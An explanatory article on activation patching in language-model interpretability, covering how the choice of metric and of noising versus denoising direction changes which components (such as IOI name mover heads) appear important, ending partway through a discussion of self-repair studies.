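# How the metric and the patching direction change the results of activation patching experiments

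## What does an activation patching experiment measure, and what must the experimenter choose?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a particular behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Then they run it on a different input, overwrite a few chosen activations with the saved ones, and measure how the output changes. If overwriting one small part changes the output a lot, that part carries information the behaviour depends on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how models compute their outputs, apply the technique mostly to language models.

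An activation patching experiment gives a number for each part of the network that the experimenter patches. That number depends on the network, but also on which inputs the experimenter pairs, in which direction they copy activations between the two runs, and how they score the output.

### Where the patch goes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, a small network that works on each position separately. Heads and MLP layers don't replace the vector they read. They add their output to it, and the running sum that builds up is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum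 after layer L, leaving out normalisation steps, as

h(L) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], for k from 1 to L,

where h(0) is the embedding of the input tokens. After the last layer the model rescales the sum and converts it into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. Because each component makes its own addition, an experimenter can swap a single one and let everything after it recompute. GPT-2 small, the model in many patching studies, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are 144 heads to try.

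### The three runs

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with factual recall. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris".

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the Colosseum prompt and saves the activations.
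2. In the corrupted run, they feed in the Louvre prompt and record the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. In the patched run, they feed in the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say one MLP layer, with its saved output from the Colosseum run. All later layers then work from the altered sum.

The experimenter compares the patched run with the corrupted run. If "Rome" has become more likely relative to "Paris", the patched component carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating the patched run for every MLP layer shows where in the network that information is located.

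An activation in the Colosseum run reflects many things at once: the text is English, it states a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting the component to zero destroys all of this information, whereas copying its activation from the Louvre run changes only the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the second prompt, patching would instead locate where the model represents the language. Patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal which part of the model determines that the answer should be a country.

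### The IOI task

Much of the evidence on patching methods comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, here "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and found that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

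They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these are name mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. Negative components like these cause problems for some metrics.

An experimenter can corrupt an IOI sentence in several ways. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives another valid IOI sentence, whose answer is now "John". Swapping key tokens for similar ones like this is called symmetric token replacement. Using three unrelated names instead leaves no right answer. The choice of corruption affects which heads the experiment finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the second "John", patched each head in turn, and missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead,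 nearly every variant of the method found all three of them.

### Two directions, and too many names

The copy can run either way between the two prompts.

| Direction | Source run (activations saved) | Destination run (activations overwritten) | What the experimenter observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Clean: "The Colosseum is in" | Corrupted: "The Louvre is in" | Which patches restore "Rome" |
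| Noising | Corrupted: "The Louvre is in" | Clean: "The Colosseum is in" | Which patches break "Rome" |

The three runs above were a denoising experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric, because a component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa.

Terminology for patching experiments varies between papers. "Causal tracing" sometimes means denoising in general and sometimes a specific experiment from 2022, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise dropping the name. They also call noising "resample ablation", and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses that term the same way. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use it as a synonym for activation patching in either direction. "Interchange intervention" comes from work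 on causal models. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running the model on a "source" and a "base" input and replacing a state in the base run with the corresponding state from the source run. Either input can be the clean one, so the term covers both directions. "Ablation" alone usually means overwriting an activation with something other than a value from a saved run, such as zeros or an average activation.

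Gaussian noise corruption has the most misleading name, because it is normally used in denoising experiments. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which is also the source of the name "causal tracing". They created the corrupted run from the original prompt, without writing a second one, by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (for example, those of "Space Needle"). The noise had three times the spread of the embeddings. They then restored clean activations into the corrupted run one at a time, which makes the experiment a denoising one. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single layer-15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

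Noise is convenient because it needs no matching prompt, but it can change the findings. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment on the MLP layers, the peak in the early-to-middle layers was two to five times higher with Gaussian noise than with symmetric token replacement. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this is tentative.

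### Scoring the output

A patched run produces tens of thousands of logits, which the experimenter must reduce to one number. In the formulas below, r is the right answer ("Rome"), w is a chosen wrong answer ("Paris"), and the sums run over every token v in the vocabulary.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit(r) − logit(w) |
| Probability | P(r) = exp(logit(r)) / Σ exp(logit(v)) |
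| Log probability | log P(r) = logit(r) − log Σ exp(logit(v)) |
| KL divergence | Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)), where p is the clean run's output distribution and q that of the run under test |
| Accuracy | Share of prompts on which r has the highest logit |

For most of these metrics, the effect of a denoising patch is the metric's value in the patched run minus its value in the corrupted run. KL divergence shrinks as the output approaches the clean one, so Zhang and Nanda subtract the patched value from the corrupted value instead.

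The difference between the log probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" equals their logit difference, because both log probabilities contain the same sum over the vocabulary, which cancels. In an early study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured gender bias by the ratio of two probabilities, for instance "he" to "she" after "The nurse said that". The ratio was about 0.14, and it rose to 13.1 when "man" replaced "nurse". The natural logarithms of these ratios are logit differences of roughly −2.0 and 2.6.

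Closely related metrics can still give different impressions. On IOI sentences, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. Its mean probability for the right name is only 49%, because words such as "the" or "her" also receive some of the probability. Every metric misses something, and accuracy most obviously misses any change too small to alter the top answer. Logit difference also needs a wrong answer to compare with, and Gaussian noise doesn't supply one, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the one from the matching symmetric replacement.

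Raw logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, so researchers usually put them on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean run has a logit difference of 3 (odds of about 20 to 1 for "Rome") and the corrupted run has −3 (20 to 1 for "Paris"). A denoising patch brings the corrupted run up to 1.5. The score is (1.5 + 3) / 6 = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the gap. Now suppose a noising patch brings the clean run down to 1.5. The score is again 0.75, but the clean run started at 1, so the patch removed only a quarter of the gap. Readers therefore need to know the patching direction to interpret a score, since 0.75 is a large effect for denoising but a modest one for noising.

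The formula is still commonly used. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it, averaged over 200 pairs, to a transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves. The score is not a true percentage. Barez and colleagues warn that it can exceed 1 when a patch overshoots the clean run, and fall below 0 when a patch moves the metric further from its clean value, as restoring a negative component can. The score can also become very large when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. For example, with a clean value of 0.2 and a corrupted value of 0.1, a patch that reaches 1.1 scores 10.

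### Searching for a circuit and testing one

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. In exploratory patching, the experimenter patches one component at a time, often across the whole model, to see which parts might be involved in the behavior being studied. They suggest starting coarsely, with the residual stream at each layer, before moving to single heads or neurons. They also suggest choosing prompts that differ as little as possible.

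Confirmatory patching tests a complete proposed circuit by patching many components together. A common test runs the clean prompt and replaces every activation outside the circuit with its corrupted counterpart. If the circuit produces the behaviour, the behaviour should persist. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the patched output matches the full model's. For confirmatory patching, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

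Miller and colleagues count four such tests, because the experimenter can patch either the circuit or its complement (the rest of the model), in either direction. Noising the circuit should destroy performance, and noising the complement should maintain it. Denoising the circuit should restore performance, and denoising the complement should not improve it.

### Seven studies, seven procedures

By 2023 researchers had combined these options in many ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies, including the three by Vig, Meng and Wang and their colleagues. The other four, all from 2023, are by Conmy and colleagues on automatic circuit search, Heimersheim and Janiak on Python docstrings, Hanna and colleagues on greater-than comparisons, and Nanda and colleagues on recalling which sport an athlete plays. In the table, a node is a component's whole output, an edge is that output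 as it reaches one later component, and a path is a chain of edges.

| Study | Parts of the model | Patched unit | Replacement value | Token positions | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean run | All | Restores the circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Node | Clean run | Specific | Restores the circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Path to discover, node to evaluate | Mean | Specific | Ablates the complement |
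| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLP layers | Edge | Corrupted run | All | Ablates the complement |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Node | Clean run | Specific to discover, all to evaluate | Restores the circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLP layers | Path | Corrupted run | All | Ablates the complement |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLP layers | Path | Corrupted run | Specific | Ablates the complement |

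No two rows of the table match, and the closest pairs differ in one column. The work by Hanna and colleagues differs from that of Nanda and colleagues only over token positions, and from that of Conmy and colleagues only over edges and paths. The metric, which the table omits, also varied. Vig and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities, Meng and colleagues a probability, Wang and colleagues mainly the logit difference, Conmy and colleagues KL divergence, and Heimersheim and Janiak a form of accuracy.

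If two of these studies had disagreed about which kind of component matters, nobody could have told whether the models differed or only the procedures did. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Nanda, who saw "little consensus" on method, held the model and task fixed while they varied the corruption and the metric. They patched only in the denoising direction and left the comparison with noising to later work.

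## How does the choice of metric change which components look important?

Suppose a model divides nearly all its probability between two answers, "Rome" and "Paris". The probability of "Rome" then depends only on the logit difference d:

P(Rome) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic function, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. At d = 0, a patch that adds 2 to d raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. At d = 4, the same patch raises it from 0.982 to 0.998. The component adds the same amount to d both times, but measured by probability it looks more than twenty times as important in the first case.

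The next table follows a patch that adds 2 to the logit difference from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | +0.016 | +1.98 | "Paris" before and after |
| −1 to 1 | +0.46 | +1.00 | Switches to "Rome" |
| 4 to 6 | +0.016 | +0.016 | "Rome" before and after |

Log probability increases about as fast as the logit difference while the right answer is unlikely. Once the right answer is the top guess, log probability is close to its maximum of zero and barely increases even if the logit difference keeps growing. This is called saturation, and it also affects probability.

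Accuracy and rank change only when one token's logit overtakes another's. Suppose five heads each add 1 to a corrupted logit difference of −2.5. An experimenter who restores them one at a time and scores by accuracy will measure no effect for any of them. If they restore the heads cumulatively, the whole change in accuracy will appear at the third head, which raises the logit difference from −0.5 to 0.5.

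Heimersheim and Nanda show these distortions together in a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and did not otherwise change. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponded to a large rise in probability, and soon afterwards both probability and log probability flattened. A reader who saw only the probability curve would think that something special happens at layer 17.

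### Why logit differences add up

The logit difference behaves better because of how a transformer produces its output. After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream h(L) by a scale factor s and compares the result with one vector u per token. Leaving constants aside,

d = (u(Rome) − u(Paris)) · h(L) / s.

Since h(L) is a sum of the components' outputs, d is also a sum, with one term per component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On an IOI sentence, this component adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability of "Mary", however, depends on all the other components.

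The additivity is only approximate, because the scale factor depends on the whole residual stream and a patch also changes the input to every later component, which may respond non-linearly.

### Factual recall: the metric changes which token matters

Zhang and Nanda tested how the metric affects a claim by Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact while processing the last token of its subject. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about Kinkakuji Temple, and used each prompt in a pair once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They restored MLP outputs at each token position, five adjacent layers at a time. To compare positions, they summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the total for the middle subject tokens.

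| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token dominates when effects are measured by probability with token replacement. When they are measured by logit difference, it is only slightly ahead with token replacement and falls behind the middle tokens with Gaussian noise. This tendency also held for other window sizes and for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

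The logistic curve probably explains part of the gap. The clean logit difference on these prompts averages 6.85, so by symmetry the corrupted runs average −6.85 under token replacement. In the two-answer case, a patch that adds 2 to the corrupted logit difference raises the probability by about 0.007, and a patch that adds 6 raises it by about 0.30. The second patch's effect is three times as large in logit difference but over forty times as large in probability. Probability therefore exaggerates the lead of whichever position already has the largest effects. The strong concentration at the last subject token is partly a product of the metric, though this doesn't tell us where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, for which there is no known ground truth.

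### Negative heads and the floor under probability

For the IOI task, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found provides an approximate answer key. Its two negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10, counting from zero). Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", restored each head's clean output in turn, and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

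Logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, but probability missed head 11.10. The corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and the detection threshold was a drop of 0.027. Patching head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, nearly three quarters of what was left, but this was still below the threshold. With Gaussian noise, the corrupted probability was 0.13, which left room for a larger drop, and probability detected both heads.

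Zhang and Nanda then made the effect of the floor more obvious by replacing all three names with unrelated ones, which left the original answer with a probability of about 0.0005. They detected neither negative head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference. The table shows how many of the two negative heads they detected with each metric, including in the runs where they corrupted the first mention of each name.

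| Corruption | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" replaced by "Mary" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second "John" noised | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First mentions replaced by random names | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First mentions noised | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All three names replaced | 2 | 0 | Not reported |

Logit difference is the only metric that gave no misleading results in these experiments. KL divergence identified both heads or neither, depending on which tokens the experimenters corrupted. When they noised the second "John", probability and KL divergence also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

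The metric also affects which helpful heads are detected. In a small four-layer model that completes Python docstrings, experiments with token replacement detected seven combinations of head and token position using logit difference, three using KL divergence and two using probability. The two heads found using probability, 3.0 and 3.6, were detected with all three metrics and usually had the largest effects. Using probability missed the earlier part of the computation, including three first-layer heads that act where the answer first appears in the prompt.

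Dividing by a probability causes a different distortion. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues introduced a metric for arithmetic tasks that averages the relative gain in the right answer's probability and the relative loss in the wrong answer's. Zhang and Nanda applied it to GPT-J and got an extremely sharp peak under token replacement. They traced the peak to the gain term, which divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny, so dividing by it magnifies every difference between layers.

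### How logit difference can mislead

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference partly because it detects negative heads. Another reason is that it ignores heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Such a head raises the probability of "Mary" but doesn't change the gap between "Mary" and "John", so it should not count if the question is how the model chooses between the names. However, logit difference can't show why the model outputs a name at all.

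A more serious weakness is that a difference can grow either because the right answer scores higher or because the wrong answer scores lower. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this matters most in denoising, because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, and anything that disrupts the model tends to weaken that preference.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and a patch carries no information about the Colosseum but damages the model, pushing its output towards a uniform distribution. The logit difference moves from −3 towards 0, and the normalised score approaches (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5. The experimenter would report that the component restores half the behaviour, although a uniform output over 50,000 tokens gives "Rome" a probability of 0.002%.

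The remedy is to look at the two answers separately. If "Rome" rose, the patch restored something. If "Paris" fell and "Rome" did not rise, the score may reflect only damage. Log probabilities are safer than raw logits for this check, because adding 1 to every raw logit doesn't change the output probabilities. Noising has a similar problem. A patch that disrupts the model in general moves the clean run's score from 3 towards 0, which makes the component look important to the choice of "Rome".

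### The case for KL divergence, and its cost

Negative components also make it hard to judge a whole circuit. Suppose the helpful components together add 4 to the logit difference and the negative ones subtract 2, so the full model reaches 2. Without the negative components, a circuit with all the helpful ones reaches 4, twice the full model's logit difference, while a circuit with only half of them can reach 2 and match the full model despite being incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

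Conmy and colleagues proposed KL divergence as an answer because it penalises any departure from the full model's output, including an improvement. The circuit that overshoots to 4 would no longer look better than the model. The half-circuit is harder to detect, because KL divergence would also be zero if the circuit produced the model's exact output on every prompt. But the omissions are unlikely to cancel on every prompt, and since KL divergence is never negative, errors on different prompts can't offset each other in the average as they can with logit difference.

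KL divergence also avoids the false positive from damage. In the Rome and Paris example, the KL divergence from the clean output is about 2.7 for the corrupted output and about 10.6 for a uniform output over 50,000 tokens. The damaging patch that scored up to 0.5 by logit difference therefore gets a clearly negative score by KL divergence.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Patching* that KL divergence needs no chosen wrong answer, so it can be used when a prompt has several acceptable completions. But they point out that it can't distinguish a component that pushes towards the right answer from one that pushes away from a wrong one.

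It also tracks variation that the experimenter may not care about. For a denoising patch, the reduction in KL divergence works out as

effect = Σ p(v) · log(q_patched(v) / q_corrupted(v)),

where p is the clean output distribution. So the metric is an average of the changes in log probability over all tokens, weighted by how likely the clean run makes each one. On IOI sentences about half the weight therefore falls on tokens other than the right name. A head that affects the choice between a name and an article can score highly without helping to identify the right name.

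KL divergence is also not linear in the logits. With two possible answers, moving the logit difference from 0 to 2 produces a divergence of 0.43, while moving it from 4 to 6 produces 0.02.

### How metric and direction interact

The direction of patching determines where a metric starts, and therefore which way it can move. The claims below follow from the definitions alone. Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments confirm only the claim about probability's lower bound.

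Noising starts from the clean run, whose KL divergence from itself is zero, so every patch that changes the output raises it. If the clean logit difference is 2, noising a helpful component might lower it to 0, and noising a negative component might raise it to 4. The effects are then −2 and +2 by logit difference, but 0.33 and 0.13 by KL divergence. Both KL values are positive, so you can't tell from them that one component helps and the other hinders. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, which already differs from the clean one, so a patch can raise or lower the KL divergence. The sign then indicates whether the output moved closer to the clean run's, which is not always the same as moving towards the right answer.

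| Metric | Denoising: restoring a negative component | Noising: disrupting a negative component |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Falls, with no floor | Rises, with no ceiling |
| Log probability | Falls, with no floor | Rises, but not above 0 |
| Probability | Falls, but not below 0 | Rises, but not above 1 |
| Accuracy | No change if the answer was already wrong | No change if the answer was already right |
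| KL divergence | Can rise or fall | Rises, as it does for a helpful component |

How much the limits matter depends on the starting probability. On IOI sentences the clean probability is about one half, so noising a negative head can raise it by up to about 0.5. In the denoising experiment that missed 11.10, restoring the head could lower the probability by at most 0.03. Probability should therefore be more likely to detect that head in noising. If a model already gave the correct answer a probability of 99%, noising would hide negative components as well.

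### What recent studies measure

Papers on circuits have often used one word, faithfulness, for two different goals: performing the task well and behaving like the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, separate them. They first compute

f = (d(circuit) − d(empty)) / (d(model) − d(empty)),

where d is the logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. They do this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plot f against size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under that curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best.

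A circuit that leaves out negative components might reach f = 1.3, which improves its performance ratio but worsens its distance. The choice of score can also change how methods compare. A method that learns which connections it can remove while preserving the model's behaviour was competitive on distance but less so on performance, as Mueller and colleagues expected from its objective. Both scores are based on the logit difference, so a circuit can reach f = 1, a distance of zero, even if it differs from the model on every token except the two answers, or only because the effects of its omissions cancel out.

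Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each costs little once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where they disagree. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, work this way. They asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to rate its confidence in its own answers using ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In their denoising experiments they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, restored clean activations at single positions, and tracked three quantities:

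- the change in stated confidence, using the midpoint of each phrase's range
- the logit of the original phrase's first token minus the mean logit of the other nine
- the share of trials in which the model's first token changed

Kumaran and colleagues rewrote the phrases so that each began with a different token, because the logits could not otherwise be used to distinguish them. All three measures recovered substantially when they restored the newline just after the answer, and none did when they restored the next token. This agreement makes it unlikely that a threshold or a saturated scale produced the result. It is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures, because all three come from the same logits.

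Zhang and colleagues report the probability difference, P(r) − P(w), alongside the logit difference. They argue that the probability difference is easier to compare across prompts because it always lies between −1 and 1, and that raw logits can be misleading when other tokens have much of the probability. Their argument is strongest for tasks with many right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", any number above 45 is correct, so they add up the probabilities of all the correct years and subtract those of the incorrect ones. For subject-verb agreement, they combine about 1,100 pairs of verbs in the same way.

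Logits of separate answers can't be added as simply as their probabilities can. For the same task, Zhang and Nanda summed the logits of the later years and subtracted those of the earlier ones. With a start year ending in 45, there are 54 later years and 45 earlier ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise their metric by 9 without changing the output probabilities. Their metric also gives a year the model would never choose as much weight as the most likely one. The pooled probability difference avoids both problems, but it still saturates near −1 and 1. The logarithm of the ratio between the two pooled probabilities would avoid all three problems, and with a single answer on each side it equals the ordinary logit difference.

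## Why can noising and denoising point to different components?

Suppose a component C drives the output and reads from two earlier components, A and B. In the clean run, A and B both carry information that supports the right answer, and in the corrupted run neither does. If C needs both inputs, the three components form an AND gate. If either input is enough, they form an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two circuits to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. The table shows the result of every single-component patch, with 1 if the output is the right answer and 0 if it isn't.

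| Run | A | B | Output with AND gate | Output with OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both directions find C in either circuit. For the AND gate, noising also finds A and B. Denoising finds neither, because restoring one input leaves the other corrupted. For the OR gate it is the reverse, since noising one input leaves the other clean and the output survives. (Heimersheim and Nanda's paragraph on the OR gate has "denoising" twice where the logic requires "noising". The correct version is that only noising C breaks the output, so noising finds just one of the three components.)

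*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that if several components can each flip a decision, patching in any one of them flips it, while ablating any one of them can leave the decision unchanged.

The same circuit can be an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on which prompt the experimenter treats as clean. Suppose a model outputs "Rome" only if components A and B both carry information about the Colosseum, and "Paris" if either carries information about the Louvre. The circuit is then an AND gate for "Rome" and an OR gate for "Paris". Copying A's activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run is denoising if the Colosseum prompt is clean, and noising if the Louvre prompt is clean. The output stays "Paris" either way, because B still carries information about the Louvre.

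### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda's longer example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize":

1. Head L0H0, in the first layer, copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace".
2. Neuron L1N42, in the next layer, reads that copy together with the embedding of "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize".

Nothing else in the model matters, and the corrupted prompts consist of random English words. Noising then finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings, because disrupting any of them removes "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel", but the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". The neuron needs both, so the head and the embedding of "Peace" are the two inputs of an AND gate.

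Restoring the neuron works because its saved value was computed in the clean run from clean versions of both inputs. The patch therefore includes the result of all the earlier computation, even though everything before the neuron in the patched run is still corrupted. In the extreme case, restoring the final residual stream at the last position recovers the clean output in any model, so it doesn't show how the model computed that output.

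Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe a successful denoising patch as identifying a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that together cover every route from the changed words to the output. The neuron is a cross-section on its own. The head and the embedding of "Peace" form another, but an experimenter who restores one component at a time will never see it. Noising finds more parts of a circuit like this one because breaking one required link, at any layer, is enough to disrupt the output.

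Path patching limits a patch to the connection between two components, so the difference between noising and denoising can be counted in connections. Denoising two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore "Prize". If the experimenter instead noises everything outside the circuit, three connections must stay clean, because the one from the head to the neuron is also needed.

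Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest corrupting only one word at a time. Working through the circuit gives these results:

| Corrupted prompt | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| Two random words | Both embeddings, head, neuron | Neuron |
| Random word, then "Peace" | "Nobel" embedding, head, neuron | "Nobel" embedding, head, neuron |
| "Nobel", then random word | "Peace" embedding, neuron | "Peace" embedding, neuron |

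If only one word is corrupted, the neuron's other input is already clean, so the two directions agree. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with prompts that differ in only a few ways, which makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

### Gates in real models

Heimersheim and Nanda compare AND gates to serial dependence, as when a later attention head relies on an earlier one, and OR gates to parallel components such as backup heads. But serial dependence acts like an AND gate only if the later component also needs a second input that the corruption has changed. In a simple chain, where A passes the answer to B and B passes it to the output, restoring A also restores B and the output, and noising and denoising each find both components.

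Backup heads are the best-known candidates for OR gates. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found three name movers and eight backup name movers, which contribute more when the experimenter disables the main ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how well the backups compensate in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Ablating all three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

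Denoising is one way to find backup heads, but Gong and colleagues found them by ablation alone. They ablated every other head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. The ranking scored 0.94 at separating the eight backups from the other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.67. But the experimenter has to know the main heads first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

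### How much does self-repair hide?

Self-repair is when later components offset an ablation. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference and backup components replace 0.7 of that when it is noised, the logit difference falls by only 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda use these proportions and point out that 30% of a large effect is usually still visible.

But two mechanisms can produce the same 0.3. A backup may take over the head's function, or a later component that had been cancelling 0.7 of the head's output may stop because there is nothing left to cancel. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls the second mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose the head adds nothing in the corrupted run, and a backup can act only if it can read the clean names.

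| | Backup takes over | Later component cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Clean run, head noised | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 |
| **Effect of noising** | **0.3** | **0.3** |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, head restored | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| **Effect of denoising** | **1** | **0.3** |

Only the first mechanism resembles an OR gate, and denoising reveals the head's full contribution only in that case. With cancellation, both directions correctly give 0.3, because that is the net contribution of the head's output.

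The 0.7 figure comes from *The Hydra Effect* by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), and it covers both mechanisms, so it does not measure how much backup heads alone replace. They ablated whole attention layers, rather than single heads, in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family by patching in activations from other prompts. The effect was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit over 1,209 factual prompts. Some of this came from later attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP layers that normally push down the most likely token and now pushed it down less. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from these MLP layers.

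Later measurements don't support a single figure either. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They compared the resulting drop in the right token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to that logit without passing through later components. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found such repair in many late-layer heads, but it varied so much between heads and between tokens that they rejected a uniform 70%. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so ablating the head raised the logit.

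Part of the repair came from the scale factor that divides the final residual stream, not from other components. This factor grows with the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and affect the output more. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the backup response in GPT-2 XL from the effect of suppression heads becoming weaker. Zeroing ten heads at once produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from the backup response. With twenty or more heads zeroed, the backup response was at least twice as large as the effect of weaker suppression. The "backup response" is the net change in all remaining heads and MLP layers, so it may include other components that stopped cancelling.

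In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on at all. An ordinary ablation compares two states, so it can't distinguish a component that activates once a signal is lost from one that always responds in proportion to it. They therefore changed the signal gradually. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to those on its opposite, and measured what later components contributed at each step.

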